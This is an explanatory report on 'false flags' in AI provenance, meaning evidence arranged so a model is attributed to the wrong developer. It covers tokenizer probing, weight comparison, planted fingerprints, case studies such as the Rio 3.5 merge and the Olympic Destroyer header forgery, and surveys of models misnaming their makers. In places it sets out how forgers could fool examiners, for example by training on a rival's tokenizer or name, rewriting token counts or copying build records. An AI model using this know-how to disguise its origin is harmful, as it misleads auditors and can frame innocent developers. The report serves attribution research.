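# False flags in AI: making a model look like another developer's work

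## What a false flag is, and what evidence it has to deceive

In artificial intelligence, a false flag is evidence deliberately arranged to make people attribute a model to a developer who did not make it. The name comes from ships that sailed under another country's flag. A false flag differs from concealment, which hides a model's origin without pointing to anyone else, and from contamination, in which a rival's traces enter a model by accident, for example because the training text included web pages that the rival's model had written. This report calls anyone who tries to establish a model's origin an examiner. An examiner could be a rival firm, a researcher, or perhaps an inspector under an agreement between states.

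A developer might use a false flag to evade a treaty, a licence or sanctions, to escape blame for harm the model does, or to discredit the rival it impersonates. A model's ancestry already matters legally. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) mentions the restrictive licences on some downloadable models, and the legal questions that arise when a model turns out to descend from one that originated in a country under export controls.

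### An unsigned model and four explanations

In an invented case, a new model appears, with no developer listed, on a marketplace that lets programmers send text to many companies' models through one connection. When users ask who made it, it names Company A, a large, well-known firm. A researcher sends it a few dozen odd strings and finds that the service's count of tokens, the units of text a model reads, matches the count from Company A's tokenizer for each string. Company A denies any connection.

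On this evidence four explanations are open:

1. Company A made the model. The denial is a lie, or the person who issued it did not know.
2. Another developer made it, and the traces are contamination. Plenty of web text shows Company A's model introducing itself, and some of it got into the training data. The matching tokenizer needs an innocent story of its own, but an easy one: Company A published it, and reusing a published tokenizer saves work.
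3. Another developer built on Company A's weights or outputs, either openly and under licence or secretly and in breach of one.
4. Another developer planted the traces so that examiners would blame Company A. Only this is a false flag.

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. A developer might secretly start from one firm's weights and then plant a different firm's name in the model. Contamination and planting are also hard to tell apart, even in principle, because they can leave identical traces in the model and differ only in what somebody intended. Any evidence of intent would be in emails and training records.

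Some real releases have resembled this scene. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counts 20 unsigned releases from nine vendors in 2025 and 2026. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, the model had hidden instructions not to reveal anything about its origin. Xi reports that users tried about 300 times to get a name out of it and received no credible answer. The research firm CTGT then compared token counts on eleven test strings, and all eleven fitted the GLM models of the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. SiliconANGLE reported a rival reading of the tokenizer that pointed to an encoding from OpenAI. Zhipu confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own.

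Ox Alpha's developer concealed its identity, which was fairly innocent, since an anonymous release lets a company see how a model does before putting its name to it. But if the hidden instructions had told the model to say OpenAI made it, both the model's description of itself and a disputed reading of its tokenizer would have wrongly pointed examiners to OpenAI.

### What can carry a trace

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a large model has billions of them. A developer who starts from a copy of someone else's weights instead of random numbers inherits the results of the earlier training. The chain of earlier models behind a set of weights is called its weight lineage. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can only send text to other models and read the replies.

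The tokenizer is a separate component with a fixed vocabulary, and an outsider can recognise it from token counts. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) illustrates this with the word "elephant", which one tokenizer treats as a single unit and another cuts into "ele", "p", "h" and "ant". The examiner sends "hello", then "hello elephant", and sees whether the token count rises by one or by four. Subtracting the first count from the second removes the effect of any hidden instructions the service adds to every message. On Pony Alpha, an earlier unsigned model, 16 of 17 test strings matched the tokenizer of Zhipu's GLM-4, against 11 for the next best candidate. davedean notes that this identifies a family of tokenizers, not a model. The attribution to Zhipu also relied on companies' habit of keeping their own tokenizer for years and on rumours of an imminent release. It was correct, since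 Pony Alpha turned out to be GLM-5, but a forger would want an examiner to make the same inference from tokenizer to developer.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher, without transferring any weights. The student can pick up the teacher's habits as well as its skills.

A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model's behaviour or weights that an examiner uses to identify it. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses a very simple one, the distribution of a model's one-word answers when it is asked many times, in four languages, for things like a random number between 1 and 100. By this measure, one service carrying a company's own flagship brand was indistinguishable from an open-weight model in the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

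A fingerprint is unintentional, whereas a planted mark is a secret response or statistical pattern that a developer deliberately builds into a model or its outputs to recognise them later. The mark may be a strange reply to a secret phrase, or a slight tilt in word choice that a reader would never notice but that the holder of a secret key can measure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, and complain that the literature does not. For example, one well-known method for planting secret responses is called "instructional fingerprinting".

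### The layers of evidence

The outermost layer consists of names and files, which are easy to change: the public listing, documentation, licence text, configuration and tokenizer file. Cisco, the networking company, which publishes a free toolkit for comparing models, warns that documentation on public repositories can be fake and that people can strip or alter the details in the files. On a marketplace, the examiner sees mostly declared settings, but these are still useful. Xi matched two of Ox Alpha's settings, its maximum input and output lengths, against OpenRouter's catalogue and cut 422 candidates to 6.

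Xi trusts such deployment details, including token counts, more than the model's behaviour, arguing that an anonymous maker cannot easily fake them. That seems right for a maker who merely stays silent, but it is much less safe against someone trying to frame a rival, because whoever runs the service also reports the numbers. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, points out that a malicious intermediary could trivially rewrite the counts.

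A model's statements about its identity are weak evidence of who developed it, as one developer's family of models shows. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Pony Alpha correctly identified itself as GLM under certain prompts. Ox Alpha, from the same family, refused to name anyone. Xi notes that copies of models from this family, running on users' own machines, have identified themselves as Claude, the American company Anthropic's model.

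Besides a model's statements, the style of its output is evidence of its origin, including its favourite words, its formatting, the spread of its answers to trivial questions, and the topics it avoids. Liu and colleagues cite work in which classifiers told the GPT, Claude and Gemini families apart from word patterns, even after rewriting and translation. They still regard such attribution as probabilistic evidence, since hidden instructions and sampling settings shift the patterns. Distillation is the more serious worry here, because the student model trains on the teacher's own output, which carries the teacher's style.

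Weights are stronger evidence than outputs. An examiner who has both models' weights can compare them layer by layer, or compute statistics that stay the same when the weights are reordered. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods that read the weights are much more reliable than methods that only query the model, and attributes the gap to the randomness of outputs. But the comparison needs both sets of weights, so if Company A keeps its weights private, having the unsigned model's weights does not help much until Company A cooperates.

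Only the developer has the knowledge needed to read the marks it planted in a model's weights or outputs. An examiner who suspects Company A must therefore usually ask Company A to run the test or hand over the secret, and Company A has a stake in the result.

The last kind of evidence is the records a developer keeps outside the model, such as training logs, intermediate versions, and purchase records for data and computing time. It also includes commitments, which are cryptographic records, published in advance, that fix a secret without revealing it. Xi advises examiners to make a commitment too, by publishing a cryptographic digest of their conclusion before the true maker comes forward, so that nobody can accuse them of changing it afterwards.

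An examiner's options at each layer depend on their access to the model. Researchers call the access black-box when the examiner can only query the model, and white-box when the examiner has its weights.

| Layer | Query access only | Weights in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Names and files | Public listing, declared settings, token counts if the service reports them | Also the tokenizer file, configuration and documentation |
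| Statements about identity | Anyone can ask, but hidden instructions may shape the answer | Anyone can ask, free of the service's hidden instructions |
| Style of output | Visible, through settings the service controls | Visible, under settings the examiner controls |
| Weights | Out of reach | Open to comparison with any other weights the examiner holds |
| Planted marks | Testable by whoever holds the secret | Testable by whoever holds the secret |
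| Outside records | Only if the developer opens them | Only if the developer opens them |

Even the modest evidence listed in the query column can be unavailable in practice. Chen tried to compare token counts for 12 new pairs of models through one marketplace account, but only 6 pairs gave enough data to judge. Some services refused requests because there were too many, and others answered normally but left out the token count.

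### Three findings that are easy to run together

"Where does this model come from?" has several answers. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, a report from Cisco and the firm VAIL, distinguish six categories of supply-chain information:

1. Organisational attribution: who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model.
2. Model-weight provenance: the chain of earlier models, further training, merges and other changes that produced the weights.
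3. Data provenance: where the training and evaluation data came from and what happened to them on the way.
4. Model-mediated training influence: which other models wrote training text, labels, critiques or reward signals.
5. Operational control: who hosts the model, updates it or keeps technical authority over it.
6. Behavioural characteristics: observable similarities, which can be evidence of a relationship but do not define one.

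The most important distinction for false flags is between developer attribution, weight lineage and influence through training data. Nvidia's Nemotron models show that these can point to different companies even when nobody is hiding anything. Nvidia publishes all of the models, but some start from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from Nvidia's own. Nvidia also documents using Qwen models to write training text. Fingerprints that Cisco and VAIL took of these models broadly matched the documented groups. An examiner could therefore correctly identify traces of Qwen in a Nemotron model but would be wrong to name Alibaba as its developer.

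Cisco has also written a standard, the Model Provenance Constitution, for when two models count as related. It requires a causal chain of weight derivation. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), compression and merging qualify. Formal distillation does too, though training on another model's synthetic text alone currently does not. Cisco's "provenance" is therefore somewhat wider than strict weight lineage, since a distilled student inherits no weights. A shared tokenizer does not count, because Cisco considers a tokenizer "a tool, not a weight". For example, Cisco treats Meta's Llama 2 and Open LLaMA as independent, even though they share a design and a tokenizer, because each developer trained its model from scratch.

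The standard accepts three kinds of proof of a link: official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the weight files, or authoritative third-party analysis. It labels doubtful pairs independent, on the reasoning that a wrong accusation does immediate damage while other checks may still catch a missed link. This protects a company that someone is trying to frame, but it also helps a developer who has hidden a real parent well. Cisco lists hidden parentage as a threat and names rewritten metadata, substituted tokenizers and chains of small modifications as ways of obscuring descent.

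If the weights of the unsigned model leak and plainly derive from Company A's, that rules out pure contamination. But Company A may have made the model, a licensee or a thief may have built on its weights, or someone may have chosen those weights because examiners would recognise them. If the weights have nothing in common with those of Company A's known models, Company A could still have trained the model from scratch.

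### How much a piece of evidence weighs

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence E is how much more probable E is under one explanation than under another:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

A ratio far above 1 favours the first explanation, a ratio far below 1 favours the second, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the examiner's view.

The model is quite likely to name Company A as its developer if Company A did make it, and nearly certain to do so if a forger trained it to. Its answer is therefore almost no help in deciding between those two explanations. Fingerprinting tools report similarity scores rather than probabilities like these. Chang and colleagues say that their scores are not calibrated probabilities, and nobody can tell from a similarity of 0.9 how often an unrelated or forged model would score as high.

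Liu and colleagues separate two attacks on an identity test. Removal, or concealment, succeeds when the test rejects a true claim, so its success rate is one minus the true positive rate. Forgery, or a false flag, succeeds when the test accepts a false claim, so its success rate is the false positive rate. Published error rates measure these attacks only if they come from models that an adversary has worked on. A false positive rate from ordinary, unrelated models measures how often the test matches them by coincidence, not how often a forger would succeed. Chen, for example, tested only naturally deployed services and claims no security against spoofing.

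The accuser may be dishonest too. In this field, a "false claim" is an attempt to prove ownership of a model that someone else made independently. *Stemma* (2026), which introduces a fingerprinting method, warns that people could misuse its scores to support such claims, and advises reading them alongside licences, documentation and development records. *DistDNA* (2026) adds that a wrong match is especially likely to do harm when the true source is not among the candidates, and calls for a process that lets the accused contest the result. This is a problem with unsigned models, because a secret developer may have released nothing to compare against. Xi's protocol therefore allows "cannot attribute" as a result. One of the 20 releases in that count had gone more than eight months without anyone establishing who made it.

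## Case reports: origins hidden, mistaken and forged

Public disputes over who made a model come in three kinds: a publisher doesn't disclose the model it built on, outsiders misidentify the developer of an anonymous model, or someone plants evidence that implicates another party. There are several well-documented cases of the first two in AI, but the best-documented case of planted evidence involves malware.

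### Hidden origins

In June 2026 IplanRIO, the technology company of Rio de Janeiro's city government, published an open-weight model with 397 billion weights. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, the model card (the description that accompanies a download), called the model "frontier-class" and "developed by IplanRIO". Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026), which came out before the dispute had spread, reported that the card described further training of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5. A member of the project had also said that this training raised Qwen's score on one mathematics test from 80.9 to 84.5. Some later accounts, including Rahman's *Rio de Janeiro's 'Homegrown' AI Was Someone Else's Model*, wrongly say that the city claimed to have built the model from scratch.

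The accusation came on 14 June from Nex-AGI, a laboratory of the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Earlier that month it had released Nex-N2-Pro, its own further-trained version of the same Qwen model. Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) asserts that IplanRIO had done no detectable training at all and had simply averaged two sets of weights, number by number:

$$W_{\text{Rio}} \approx 0.6\,W_{\text{Nex}} + 0.4\,W_{\text{Qwen}}$$

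It helps to subtract Qwen from both sides:

$$W_{\text{Rio}} - W_{\text{Qwen}} \approx 0.6\,(W_{\text{Nex}} - W_{\text{Qwen}})$$

The left side is everything that changed between Qwen and Rio. The right side is 60 percent of what Nex-AGI's training had changed. If IplanRIO had trained Qwen independently, the weights would also have changed, but two separate training runs have practically no chance of changing billions of weights in exact proportion. Nex-AGI found the same ratio in all 60 layers and every component of the network, to thousands of standard deviations. It could not express other developers' fine-tuned models as blends of this kind. Nex-AGI has an interest in the result, but all three sets of weights were public, so anyone with enough storage could repeat the measurements.

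Nex-AGI also asked the model who it was. The deployed version of Rio came with a hidden instruction saying that it was Rio. With the instruction removed, the model recited Nex-AGI's description of itself word for word. It named Nex in 95 of 120 answers (79%) and Rio in none, according to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), which warns that answers about identity do not prove origin by themselves. This applies even to the recited description, which a model could have learned through contamination, by training on text that Nex had written. The comparison of weights ruled that out, though Rahman credits the recital. The absence of "Rio" from the answers suggests that nobody had trained the name into the weights, but it doesn't show that Rio's team did no training of its own, because a team can train a model to do mathematics without teaching it a new name.

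IplanRIO admitted the merge. In a statement printed in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026), it said that both models' licences allowed such use and that merging saved the city money. It said it had planned to follow the merge with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the student model's own answers, but an operational failure led it to publish test files instead of the finished model. In the revised model card, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, prefeitura-rio names both parent models, apologises "profusely" and promises to upload the correct version.

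If IplanRIO uploaded an intermediate merge by mistake, that would explain why the files show no training of its own. It would not explain why the first card credited Qwen and left out Nex, an omission IplanRIO attributed to human error. An examiner could settle whether the further training took place by subtracting the merge from the finished model and seeing whether anything substantial was left, and could then test which of the two versions scores 84.5. IplanRIO had still only promised the finished model when the revised card showed 190,694 downloads over the previous month.

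Nobody has shown that IplanRIO meant to hide Nex, and the model card and weights would be the same whether the omission was deliberate or careless. Even a deliberate omission would be concealment rather than a false flag, because IplanRIO put its own name on the model. IplanRIO credited only Qwen, and that credit was accurate, because Nex-N2-Pro also descends from Qwen. Crediting only a more distant ancestor is a rather effective way to hide a direct one, since an examiner who checks the declared link will find that it holds.

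The weights also could not show who did the merging. Nex-AGI had published its model for anyone to download, so a third party could have made the same blend to embarrass it, and the equation above would hold just as well. The equation establishes which models the weights came from. The evidence that IplanRIO merged them is its account on the download site and its admission.

Brasil 247's opinion column *O Algoritmo da Ilusão* later gave the model a false origin. It claims that scientists from the Beijing company 01.AI exposed the model as 60% Yi-34B and 40% "Yi-XLarge". Neither 01.AI nor its models were involved. Yi-34B also could not have been averaged into Rio, because averaging weights number by number requires models of the same shape, and Yi-34B has fewer than a tenth as many weights. But the column gets the percentages and the removed instruction roughly right, so a reader who knew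 the outline of the case could easily mistake it for confirmation.

01.AI had faced a real dispute of this sort in November 2023, when it released Yi-34B. Eric Hartford, a developer who adapts open-weight models, pointed out that Yi had the same design as Meta's Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two of the tensors, the blocks that store a model's weights. He asked 01.AI to restore the original names, partly so that software written for Llama would work with Yi. 01.AI agreed, and said it had changed the names for its experiments and had trained the model from scratch.

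Many people took the renaming as a sign that Yi was a relabelled Llama, though two models can have identical tensor names and completely different weights. The research group EleutherAI later defended 01.AI on this ground, adding that many developers reuse Llama's design. Under Cisco's standard, Open LLaMA counts as independent of Llama, and so would a Yi trained from scratch. 01.AI had therefore obscured the source of a design, and again the evidence did not show whether it meant to. The disputes over Huawei's Pangu and Upstage's Solar are harder to settle because they concern similarities in the weights themselves.

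Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor, announced its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying what it was built from. The weights were not available to examine, but a user then found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the service's traffic. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is usually short for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open base, and said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model had gone into that base. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the use was authorised through a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said it was a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi at the start.

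Here too the public evidence leaves the motive open. The original clue was weak, because whoever runs a service chooses its internal identifiers and could label a model of any descent "kimi". People were right to believe this one because a company hiding a parent model has no reason to invent such a label, and both companies later confirmed it. If a company had been trying to implicate Moonshot, however, it would have had good reason to invent the label. The same string would then have been almost worthless as evidence, and an examiner could not have told the two situations apart from the string alone.

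### Mistaken origins

On 11 March 2026 an unsigned model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and many developers concluded that it was the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In tests that Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* describes, the model called itself "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and said that its training data ran to May 2025, the same cut-off that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* lists a trillion parameters (weights) and room for a million tokens of text, about what people expected of the DeepSeek release they were already waiting for.

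About a week later Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, said Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The head of its MiMo team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek.

The clues fitted DeepSeek, but they fitted other companies almost as well. Any Chinese laboratory's model might describe itself as Chinese. Laboratories that train models at around the same time often have similar cut-off dates, and models' reports of their own cut-off dates are unreliable. The size matched only a rumoured figure for a model that DeepSeek had not released.

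Some invented numbers show how little this adds up to. Suppose that ten laboratories could plausibly have made the model, all equally likely at the outset, so that the odds on DeepSeek are 1 to 9. Suppose also that each of three clues (the self-description, the date and the size) is twice as probable if DeepSeek made the model as if one of the others did. Then

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{8}{9}$$

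which is slightly worse than even odds. Even this is generous, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent. The general expectation of a DeepSeek release probably did much of the remaining work. It made one candidate vivid, while a phone company's model hardly came to mind.

Xiaomi concealed its authorship, but nothing on record suggests that it arranged the resemblance to DeepSeek. Being mistaken for DeepSeek still brought the model a good deal of attention, so Xiaomi got most of the benefit of a false flag without planting anything. A forger could learn from this that a vague hint may be enough to mislead people who already expect a particular company's release.

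Guesses about Ox Alpha were more accurate, and the evidence that Zhipu made the model goes beyond press reports. The marketplace entry, OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), now identifies it as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. The company's own announcement, Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes it as "previously previewed as Ox Alpha". TechNode reports that the weights are also available, so anyone who saved Ox Alpha's answers can try the same questions on the published model. Falsely claiming a popular anonymous model would be possible but risky, because the marketplace knows who supplied it and the real maker would have good reason to object.

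*What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that the evidence for Zhipu before the announcement included the token counts, the way the model encoded video, and responses nearly identical to those of Zhipu's models. Some analysts thought Xiaomi was more likely because it had tested models anonymously before, as with Hunter Alpha. The people who guessed correctly had compared Ox Alpha with a model they could query, whereas the popular guess about Hunter Alpha had relied on a model that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen.

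The published weights showed that identifying the developer from the model's architecture could also have given the wrong answer. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* reports that 34 of the model's attention layers, which let it relate different parts of a text to each other, use a design called Kimi Delta Attention, in a pattern resembling that of Moonshot's Kimi Linear. Another 11 use attention components found in DeepSeek's models, and the connections that carry information from layer to layer follow the style of DeepSeek V4. An examiner who had only a diagram of the model might well have named Moonshot or DeepSeek, but Zhipu was not impersonating either of them. Developers publish designs that work and their competitors adopt them, so a shared design is weak evidence of who made a model, whether the developer used it innocently or to mislead an examiner.

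### Forged origins

A search up to 7 October 2026 found no documented case of a developer planting a rival's identity in a model so that people would attribute the model to that rival. Models that give a rival's name are common, but contaminated training data can cause this. American companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, but that is an accusation of copying, not of framing another developer. Documenting a false flag would take evidence such as a training set written to teach the wrong name, or testimony from someone who worked on it.

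Malware investigators have dealt with forged origins for longer, and in one case they worked out in detail how the forgery was done. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware brought down the organisers' Wi-Fi and website, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Talos, Cisco's security research group, named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

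The early evidence pointed to several countries. The security firm Intezer found code fragments that also appeared in the tools of groups associated with China. Talos saw resemblances to NotPetya, the destructive 2017 malware that several governments had just blamed on Russia. It also found a file name similar to ones that Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had used in attacks on banks. North Korea's hostility to the South made it an easy suspect, although it had sent athletes to these Games.

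The strongest clue was the Rich header, a short scrambled record that Microsoft's software writes near the start of a Windows program when assembling it. The header lists the versions of the tools that built the program and how many components each tool produced. Microsoft never documented it, Windows does not need it to run the program, and many malware writers do not know it exists. Two programs built separately will rarely have identical headers. The Moscow security firm Kaspersky found that the header of Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the part that destroys data, exactly matched the header of an earlier Lazarus wiper and nothing else in Kaspersky's large collection of files.

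If coincidence is the only alternative, such a match is overwhelming evidence for Lazarus. But anyone who has a copy of the Lazarus program can paste its header into another file, which guarantees a match. The likelihood ratio between "Lazarus wrote this" and "someone copied Lazarus's header" is therefore about 1, however many unrelated files fail to match. This real investigation shows that a method's false positive rate can be low for ordinary files but high for forgeries.

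Kaspersky's researchers grew suspicious partly because the attackers' methods on a victim's network they had examined in South Korea did not look like those of Lazarus. They then compared the header with the program itself. The header indicated that the wiper was built with Visual C++ 6, a Microsoft development tool from 1998. But the code included material from the standard libraries of Visual Studio 2010, including a reference to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual C++ 6 came out. The header therefore could not be accurate, and Kaspersky concluded in March 2018 that somebody had copied it deliberately to mislead investigators.

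This is about as close as technical evidence gets to showing intent. A programmer might reuse a rival's code by accident or for convenience. But a build record does nothing for the program, so copying one from a group's wiper into a different wiper has hardly any purpose except to deceive somebody who knows where to look.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the forger. The case against Russia came mostly from outside the file. Within weeks of the attack, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials blamed the GRU, Russian military intelligence, and said it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security firm FireEye, later traced the attackers' servers to an internet address that the FBI had connected with the 2016 intrusions into American election systems. In October 2020,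 American prosecutors announced charges against six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The British government said the same day that the GRU had disguised itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Russia denied involvement, and the charges have not led to convictions.

An examiner can use the same method on AI models, checking whether the trace that points to a culprit agrees with the rest of the evidence. If a service reports token counts that fit Company A's tokenizer, the examiner can check whether the model's other behaviour is what that tokenizer would produce. If a model card lists a parent model, the examiner can compare the weights, as Nex-AGI did. But a model's developer need not make the Olympic forger's mistake, which was to copy a header describing tools the forger had not used. Building the whole wiper with those old tools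 would have been inconvenient but possible, and the header would then have been consistent with the rest of the program. A developer who trains a model with a rival's tokenizer likewise avoids the inconsistency, because the model really does use that tokenizer.

The cases are also a biased sample. In every dispute above that ended with a firm answer about an AI model, the answer came at least partly from a party that already knew the model's origin. IplanRIO and Cursor admitted using another developer's weights, while Xiaomi and Zhipu wanted credit for their models. Someone running a false flag would not want credit and would have a strong reason never to admit anything. A successful false flag would be recorded as a solved case with the wrong company named, perhaps despite that company's denial.

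So the absence of known forgeries says something about clumsy ones and much less about good ones. If developers had planted N false flags, and each had independently had a probability p of exposure, the chance of seeing none exposed would be

$$P(\text{none exposed}) = (1-p)^N$$

With ten forgeries and an even chance of catching each, the chance of catching none is about one in a thousand, so the empty record would be good evidence that there were not that many. If the chance of catching each is 5%, the chance of catching none is about 60%. Nobody knows the chance of catching a forged AI model, p, and case reports cannot be used to estimate it because they leave out the forgeries that examiners missed. To estimate p, someone has to make models of known origin and test whether examiners identify that origin correctly.

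## Surveys: how often models name the wrong maker

In surveys of self-identification, researchers ask ordinary released models who made them and count the wrong answers. The true makers are known, so the counts show how often models name a rival developer when, as far as anyone knows, no developer is trying to frame another. An examiner needs that base rate to judge how much evidence a model's answer provides about its maker.

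### A learned answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It answers "Who made you?" like any other question, using patterns from its training text and the text it is given. Its weights contain no label identifying who trained it. The name it gives may come from the web pages and books used in its first training, from the example answers its developer later used to turn it into an assistant, or from a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a service places before the user's message.

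A thread on Google's developer forum shows how the system prompt can affect what a model calls itself. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, ihssmaheel reported that Claude Opus identified itself as Claude Sonnet 4 in Google's coding tool Antigravity. Someone replied that models often guess their version unless the system prompt states it, and that the same question in Antigravity had given them the answer "I'm Antigravity".

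Without a system prompt, the name a model gives itself depends on its training text. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (July 2026) examines this in OLMo-3-32B, whose pretraining text is searchable and mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. Before any training as an assistant, the model claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers to identity questions. After training on human-written answers to everyday questions, the figure rose to 45.5%. Learning to behave like an assistant apparently made the model more likely to use the name of the best-known assistant.

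The experimenters also trained models on 1,000 everyday answers written by Claude Sonnet 4, after filtering out anything that mentioned an AI model or company. OLMo then called itself Claude in 52.8% of answers, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, a finished assistant model, the rate was 40.3% with Claude's answers and 4.0% with human ones. The proposed explanation is that the models had already learned from web text what Claude's prose looks like and that its writer calls itself Claude. Rewriting Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English nearly eliminated the effect in two of the three models tested.

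The experimenters ran each set-up only once, with 22 identity questions, and some models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, hardly changed. But if a thousand answers that never mention Claude can have this effect, a developer who trains a model directly on the wrong name should find it even easier. Developers can also easily remove a name. In 2023, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, caused a scandal when it appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. When researchers tested it a year later, it answered every identity question with the same sentence naming iFlytek.

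### Counting the wrong names

That test of Spark was part of the first systematic survey, by Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They drew on 77 questions and stopped questioning a model as soon as it gave a confused answer. Seven of the 27 models (26%) gave one. The researchers also counted false claims about a model's abilities as confusion, but naming the wrong creator was the most common kind.

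To find the cause, Li and colleagues also compared how often each confused model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with how often the model it had named used them. The patterns differed, so they attributed the confusion to hallucination (the invention of plausible falsehoods) instead of copying. This is decent evidence against a relabelled copy of the rival's model but poor evidence against distillation, because a student model can learn a teacher's name without matching its grammar. They also assumed that every developer was acting in good faith, so their survey cannot show how many of the wrong names somebody had planted.

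In January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues found almost the same proportion in *Just Ask*, where 11 of 41 commercial models (27%) named an organisation that had not developed them. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the models and the definition had both changed. Zheng and colleagues were mainly trying to extract hidden instructions, so they used persuasion and role-play as well as plain questions. Five models named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. These counts add up to more than 11 because some models named two developers, depending on the phrasing. Six of the 11 never named the right developer.

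That count includes a model from a company called Morph, but the paper's own list of models does not include it. The count also includes TNG Tech's Chimera for naming DeepSeek. TNG builds its Chimera models from DeepSeek's weights, so that answer names the source of the weights instead of the model's developer.

The better source for plain questions is *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 sweep of 102 models. It sent each model 56 messages through OpenRouter, in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. The messages ranged from "What is your name?" to "hi". Thirty-eight models (37%) claimed to be a different model at least once. The count is given as 36 in the introduction and 38 in the results section, but 38 must be right because the other 64 models were consistent. Rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a wrong name 77% of the time,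 Kimi K2.5 39% and Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, 27%. The sweep searched the models' visible reasoning as well as their answers, so some wrong names may not have appeared in the final reply.

A larger sweep followed by August. *Who do LLMs self identify as* (2026) covers 190 models and reports that about 60% gave a wrong name at least once. That sounds like a problem getting worse, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. "At least once" depends heavily on how many times the surveyor asks. If a model gives a wrong name with probability *p* on each of *n* independent questions, then

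$$P(\text{at least one wrong name}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that names the wrong maker in 1% of its answers has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, which would put it on a list of confused models. An examiner who has one answer from one model should care about the rate per answer, which is tiny for most models.

Krishna and Jain used less direct questions in *Stemma* (August 2026), a different work from the fingerprinting paper of the same name. One of their 12 prompts describes a museum exhibit about the model and asks how a label beginning "This creation was developed by" would continue. Another asks which organisation a detective in a film should accuse of building the model. If the model dodged the question, an automated questioner followed up up to three times. Across 16 models, the share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0 to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5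 the highest. Kimi K2.5 reached 61% and Step 3.5 Flash 66%, well above their rates in the March sweep.

Some of that increase must be role-play, because a model that invents a museum label is doing what the user asked. Krishna and Jain also used another AI model to judge the conversations, and when they checked some of its verdicts, they found it inconsistent about what counted as a direct claim. The changes between versions are more informative than the rates themselves. Kimi's rate fell from 61% to 11% between K2.5 and K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74% to 14% between 3.5-Plus and 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the later versions more firmly on their own names, but they call their findings correlational. If they are right, a model can stop naming the wrong maker even if its developer uses rivals' outputs as much as before.

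### Claude, asked in Chinese

Claude, the model that others are most often suspected of copying, sometimes misidentifies itself too. In the March sweep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only in Chinese, saying that it was ChatGPT and that DeepSeek had developed it. APIYI's *Claude identity confusion* describes customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud and found that it called itself "Claude 4.5", "Qwen" or "DeepSeek" on different runs, mostly in Chinese.

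A model may name the wrong maker without having been distilled from that maker's model. One reader of the sweep raised the possibility that Claude gave the wrong name because Anthropic had trained it on DeepSeek's Chinese answers. Another called this extremely unlikely and pointed out that models with older training text, and no name in their later training, used to claim to be Siri or Alexa. Those models had presumably learned that an assistant has a name and supplied a familiar one.

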